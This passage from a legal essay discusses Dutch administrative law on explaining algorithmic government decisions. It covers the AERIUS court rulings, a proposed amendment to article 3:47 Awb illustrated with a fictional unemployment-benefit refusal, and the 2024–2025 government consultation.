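Meuwese and Wolswinkel traced the Commission's approach back to product safety law. Providers must ensure that a system meets the requirements, usually by assessing it themselves, and the organisation that uses it must follow the instructions. They found the individual almost absent from the proposal and saw a role for national law in the relationship between authorities and citizens. The final Act partly addresses this by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Member states must also appoint supervisors, and Meuwese and Wolswinkel thought existing Dutch regulators could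 share the supervision. Meuwese returned to the Act's place in Dutch law in a 2026 article on the draft implementing bill, then out for consultation.

A larger gap remains because the Act does not cover systems that only apply human-written rules. Al Khatib and colleagues point out that authorities use such systems both for decisions and for selection. The childcare model would fit the Act's definition of AI because developers trained it on past cases. DUO's distance rule would not, although it too could lead inspectors to visit the homes of students who had done nothing wrong. SyRI is hard to classify because the State never disclosed its model.

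Dutch courts could narrow the gap. Meuwese and Wolswinkel expected that administrative judges might draw on the Act when interpreting general duties such as careful preparation, even for systems outside its scope. But that would again depend on someone bringing a case, so Al Khatib and colleagues want the legislature to amend the Awb.

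## From the AERIUS rulings to a proposed duty to explain algorithms

The courts had already filled part of the gap by the time al Khatib and colleagues asked the legislature to act. The leading case concerns AERIUS, a program that calculates the amount of nitrogen deposited on nature areas by activities such as farming and road traffic.

### What the AERIUS rulings require

Under a national nitrogen programme, people had to calculate nitrogen deposition with the AERIUS software, and authorities based decisions partly on the results. On 17 May 2017 the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that such software is useful but feared that it would put the parties in unequal positions. Someone who wants to challenge a permit cannot check the result without knowing the choices, data and assumptions behind it, so the program is a "black box" to them.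 The principle at stake is equality of arms, which is part of the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

In 2024, two ministries summarised the ruling in *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a discussion paper for a public consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl. Under the ruling, as they summarise it, the authority must publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and without being asked. Outsiders must be able to assess them, or have an expert do so, and contest them with arguments. The judge must be able to use the same information to test whether the decision is lawful.

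The court refined this on 18 July 2018 in the Blankenburg case, which concerned a new motorway link. It distinguished the data that a user enters for a particular project from the standard data and calculation models in the program. The authority must provide the project data unasked, because people need them to decide whether to appeal. It need not attach every map and table, provided the decision makes clear which choices it made when entering the data. It has to hand over the standard data and models only on request. For example, if a nature organisation suspects that the authority entered too few lorries, it should be able to check this from the decision. If it suspects that the program underestimates the nitrogen from each lorry, it has to ask for the model.

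A month later the Supreme Court, the highest court in tax cases, took the same approach to the property valuations on which municipalities base their property tax. De Poorter and Goossens report in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* (2019) that the highest social security court followed that year. They interpret the rulings as the beginning of a right to information and explanation, which the Council of State derived from the ordinary duty to give reasons.

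The right has gaps. Johan Wolswinkel examined it in a 2022 report for the VAR. *Van xAI naar beter bestuursrecht* (2022), by his fellow administrative lawyer Schuurmans, reviews that report. Wolswinkel found the distinction between project data and standard data hard to apply to other systems. If a model is trained on old benefit files, for instance, it is unclear which category the training data would fall into. The rulings do not settle whether an authority must publish source code, or how it should explain an individual outcome. They also concentrate on what a judge needs, which is of little use to someone who never goes to court.

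De Poorter and Goossens' more basic worry is the "transparency fallacy", a borrowed term for the illusion that a right to an explanation improves the decisions themselves. A system may be opaque because a company protects its intellectual property, because the judge and the authority lack expertise, or because no human can follow the model. Disclosure works reasonably well against company secrecy but hardly helps when nobody can follow the model. De Poorter and Goossens therefore also want the authority to satisfy itself that the algorithm was applied with care, as it already must when it relies on an outside adviser's investigation.

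### Analogue and digital administrative law

The AERIUS rulings rest on an ordinary principle, so they fit the view that administrative law needs no separate rules for computers. R. van Doesburg defended this view at an expert meeting of the Dutch Senate in October 2021. He argued that a formal decision should meet the same requirements whether or not a computer helped to prepare it. If the computer cannot meet them, in his view, someone must improve it or people must do that part of the work.

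Wolswinkel calls the traditional approach "analogue" administrative law and proposes developing a "digital administrative law" as its counterpart, with algorithmic decisions as a separate category. If an authority wanted to use a self-learning model that nobody can explain in ordinary language, an analogue lawyer would forbid it, while a digital lawyer would look for a technical check, such as a second program that compares many similar cases and reconstructs which factors probably determined the outcome. Meuwese points out that companies already do something similar to estimate whether an objection to a traffic fine will succeed. Authorities have the data to do this for their own decisions, and she asks whether the public may expect them to do so.

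She thinks the two approaches can be combined, and cites Wolswinkel's own recommendations, which include transparent decision rules and consistent outcomes, as an example. His position is not far from Van Doesburg's. Schuurmans notes that he wants no higher standard of transparency for automated decisions than for human ones, although he would also have authorities disclose things a human decision-maker does not have, such as source code. She asks whether his demand for a complete and understandable statement of reasons amounts to a ban on complex self-learning systems. She also wonders whether a system used to study soil acidification in a nature reserve should be treated differently from one that interferes with fundamental rights.

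Van Doesburg is surely right that a refused applicant deserves equally good reasons whether a computer or an official made the decision. But an agency that accepts this still has to work out what to put in the letter when the reason is a line of code.

Meuwese makes a different objection in her May 2022 lecture. She says that believing existing principles are enough to restrain algorithms is a mild form of ignoring the problem, and one that tempts lawyers. She accepts that these principles have normative force, meaning that they determine what an authority ought to do, but doubts whether they have the regulating force to change how people build and use a system. She has the same doubt about AERIUS. She calls the case a successful translation of principles into rules for authorities, but is not convinced that such rules reach the staff who design a system and select files.

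Some evidence supports her doubt. When the ministries asked public bodies about their practice, the SVB, which pays state pensions, said it used algorithms to establish entitlements under several schemes. It described them in a register but did not expressly mention them in its letters. The driving licence agency referred people to the privacy statement on its website. An earlier study by the association of municipalities had found that municipalities mostly discussed their algorithms only after questions from the public, the media or the council. A few organisations' descriptions of themselves are no substitute for a survey, but these fit the experience of al Khatib and colleagues, who say that the automated decisions they received rarely explained the algorithm.

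### The clause, applied to a refusal

In 2024 Meuwese and three co-authors proposed an addition to article 3:47 Awb. It would apply whenever an authority has used software to take a formal decision or to select a case for a check, including software for supporting calculations, such as AERIUS. It would cover both data-driven and rule-based algorithms, including the simple rule-based software that the EU AI Act excludes.

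The clause lists five things that the reasons must contain. Each would add to the letter sent to the stage carpenter whom the fictional unemployment program rejected. At present, that letter might state only that she is not unemployed within the meaning of article 16.

| Required by the clause | Possible text in the carpenter's letter |
|---|---|
| Notice that the authority used automation | Software took this decision. No official assessed your application. |
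| Grounds for choosing automation | We receive many similar applications and think that software can assess this condition reliably. |
| Explanation in plain language | We treat you as available for work if you have registered with an employment agency or sent four written applications in the past four weeks. According to our data, you have done neither. |
| Personal data used | Hours worked before and after dismissal; agency registration: none; written applications: none. |
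| Legal provisions behind the rules and data | Articles 15 and 16 of the Unemployment Insurance Act, and the provisions under which we obtained your data. |

The carpenter now knows that her phone calls to workshop managers did not count, and she can raise this in an objection. She can also challenge the grounds for choosing automation, since the UWV would have to defend leaving the judgment of availability to software. On this point al Khatib and colleagues go beyond the AERIUS rulings. They also want the information included with the first decision, because people need it to decide whether to object. Existing provisions on access to the case file mainly help those who have already started proceedings.

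The last row of the table is the most awkward for the agency, which cannot cite a statutory provision for the figure of four applications.

The letter could still be better. Wolswinkel draws on research into how people understand explanations, which Schuurmans summarises. A good explanation gives one or two causes and shows why this outcome occurred rather than another. For the carpenter, the most useful sentence might be, "If you had registered with an agency, you would have received the benefit." The proposed clause does not require such a comparison, and a long overview of data and provisions could make it hard to find.

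The explanation is harder to write for a data-driven model, but Al Khatib and colleagues consider it even more important in that case. They suggest that national law should prescribe how authorities document a model's training and use, so that an official could at least say which categories of past data the model used and how it arrived at a selection. They accept that a citizen and an expert need different versions of the explanation.

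### Policy rules for the choices in between

Because the source for the four applications is missing, they also propose that authorities should systematically record how they use their discretion and interpret open statutory terms, and publish the result as policy rules. At present, these choices may be recorded in internal memos, technical design documents or the software itself. If a policy rule on availability were published, the carpenter's letter could refer to it, and a trade union could criticise the number of applications before the program rejected anyone.

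The proposal does not turn the algorithm itself into a policy rule. Some scholars argue that rule-based algorithms already are policy rules, and de Poorter and Goossens write that algorithmic models legally take the form of general rules or policy rules. Al Khatib and colleagues disagree. They see an algorithm as only a formal rendering of legislation and policy, and argue that giving it its own legal status would reverse the proper order, in which people with the right expertise and authority first settle the policy and programmers can then link each line of code to it.

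The four authors deliberately leave open whether the Awb should oblige authorities to adopt policy rules. Article 4:82 already gives authorities an incentive to do so, because they may justify a decision by referring to a fixed practice only if they have laid that practice down in a policy rule. Legislators expected this to be enough, but some thirty years later the authors conclude that it has not worked. A general duty has drawbacks, however, because it is often unclear when a series of decisions has become a fixed practice, and municipalities would lose some freedom to shape their own powers. A duty limited to automated decisions, or to particular powers in particular statutes, would interfere less. The authors would first wait to see what the new article 3:47 achieves.

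Publication sometimes requires no new duty. After criticism in a newspaper in 2022, the tax authorities began to publish their internal expert groups' positions on how to interpret tax law. Their IT specialists also use these positions when they specify systems.

Policy rules help less with selecting people for checks, where there is often no statutory term to interpret. For this, the four authors rely mainly on a clear, public enforcement policy that shows why the indicators fit within the law.

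### Would more detail change practice?

Al Khatib and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, authorities must already disclose the rules and data behind an automated decision, because the duty to give reasons has no exception for technology. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights went further in 2023, arguing that an authority violates the current article 3:47 if it could not have reached a decision without an algorithm and neither mentions nor explains that algorithm. This raises the question of why agencies that disregard a general duty would obey a detailed one.

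Whether the clause would help depends partly on why agencies disregard the law. If they do not know what it demands, a list helps. The association of municipalities told the government that it wanted clear limits instead of open norms. A list also helps applicants, who can point to a missing item without arguing about what "sound reasons" means. But the four authors also mention that organisations often lack control over their own algorithms. A clause cannot give an agency knowledge it lacks, though it may force the agency to acquire it. Article 4:82 was also meant to make authorities write down what they did, and its history is a warning. The clause would probably improve letters from agencies that already document their systems, and have much less effect on the others unless courts annul decisions for missing explanations.

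The ministries had different doubts. In their paper on Internetconsultatie.nl, they point out that nearly every government decision involves a computer somewhere, so some limit on the information is unavoidable. They add that where software applies black-and-white rules, the outcome should be the same as with an official, and a notice might only cause unrest. This is a fair point about the hours test, but not about the carpenter's availability.

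Authorities also fear that openness would expose their enforcement strategy, and the ministries agree that enforcement must sometimes take priority. The fear has some basis, since a student who knows DUO's distance rule and wants to cheat can register at an address close to the university. Yet the clause contains no exception for such cases. The Institute for Human Rights has suggested a binding, independent review beforehand for algorithms that cannot be made public. That seems better than letting each agency decide what to keep secret. An agency could still tell people that it used a selection rule without revealing every indicator.

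Meuwese had identified a limit that is harder to overcome in her 2023 inaugural lecture, a year before the clause appeared. She said a separate Awb provision on explanation could be an important signal, but would again concern only how an algorithm worked out in a formal decision. The clause has this limit. If an agency checks an application before deciding on it, even a letter of approval would have to mention the selection. But a student who keeps her grant after a home visit receives no new decision, and so no explanation. The SyRI court demanded transparency even without a formal decision, but it applied the right to privacy, not the Awb.

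### Information without a formal decision

Meuwese's ideal is a secure personal digital environment where people could see what happens to their data and which factors might become decisive, before any decision is made and whether or not one follows. She admits that this would take an enormous investment.

The proposal would also require a different algorithm register. In 2023 Meuwese complained that people could find an algorithm in the register only if they already knew it existed and knew its exact name, and that even then a search often failed. Someone who wonders why inspectors came to the door will not know the name of a risk model. She wants better search technology and regular reports on how each algorithm performs, which the personal environment could link to. She also supports Lokin's idea of tailoring the information to the person who consults it.

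More information does not automatically mean more knowledge. If an authority sent someone a file of everything that might be relevant, or opened all its systems, the recipient would be overwhelmed and other people's privacy would suffer. Waiting for people to ask also works poorly, because they cannot be expected to know what to ask for. Meuwese sees this as the core of the unequal information position that the AERIUS rulings recognise. She suggests that carefully developed AI could help people interpret what they find. That could make the information usable, but people would then depend on another system whose selection they cannot easily check.

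Some people do not dare to ask. Meuwese again takes her example from nitrogen policy, where the government offered farmers a short online test to find out whether they qualified for a scheme for the largest emitters. Many did not fill it in because they feared the government would later use their answers against them. An explanation clause cannot remove this fear. Meuwese thinks authorities have to earn trust by showing that they take such information seriously. They could, for instance, publish an honest account of what they found when they examined their own algorithms, or an overview of when appeals to a hardship clause succeed. She thinks they should sort out their own practices before they promise citizens access to everything.

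### The bill and the consultation

The government could have included the clause in the *Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*, a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the Awb, on which it consulted the public in 2024. The draft would require authorities to give reasons that the people concerned can understand and to include contact details in their decisions. The government left algorithms to the separate discussion paper, although the lower house had already asked it to examine how every decision could disclose the use of an algorithm or risk profile. The ministries thought it was too early to decide on legislation, but they mentioned French law, which has specific rules on disclosing algorithmic decisions, as an interesting example.

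The paper drew sixteen responses. Meuwese and colleagues submitted a version of their proposal and suggested a public register of decision rules. The digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom proposed something similar. The Council for the Judiciary wondered whether a specialised investigating judge for AI might be useful in administrative law.

The state secretary responsible for digitalisation, van Marum, reported the outcome to parliament on 11 July 2025 in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (van Marum, 2025). He found broad support for more transparency about individual decisions and cited the article by Meuwese and her co-authors as a concrete proposal. But he kept the proposal out of the bill, whose changes to the duty to give reasons do not specifically concern algorithms. Instead he announced two further lines of work, one on whether the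 Awb needs additional rules and the other on what citizens need and which methods work in practice. Agencies, lawyers and courts were to discuss what a statement of reasons must contain for people to contest a decision effectively. One option was to put part of the explanation in the decision letter and the rest online.

Van Marum said more about tools that resemble Meuwese's personal environment. A government website already shows which kinds of personal data authorities use for particular decisions and where the data come from. The government was also developing a standard for logging each use of a person's data across organisations, and was considering whether to give citizens access to the log. For the carpenter, such a log might show that the UWV had looked for an agency registration and found none, but not why the UWV thought four applications were enough.
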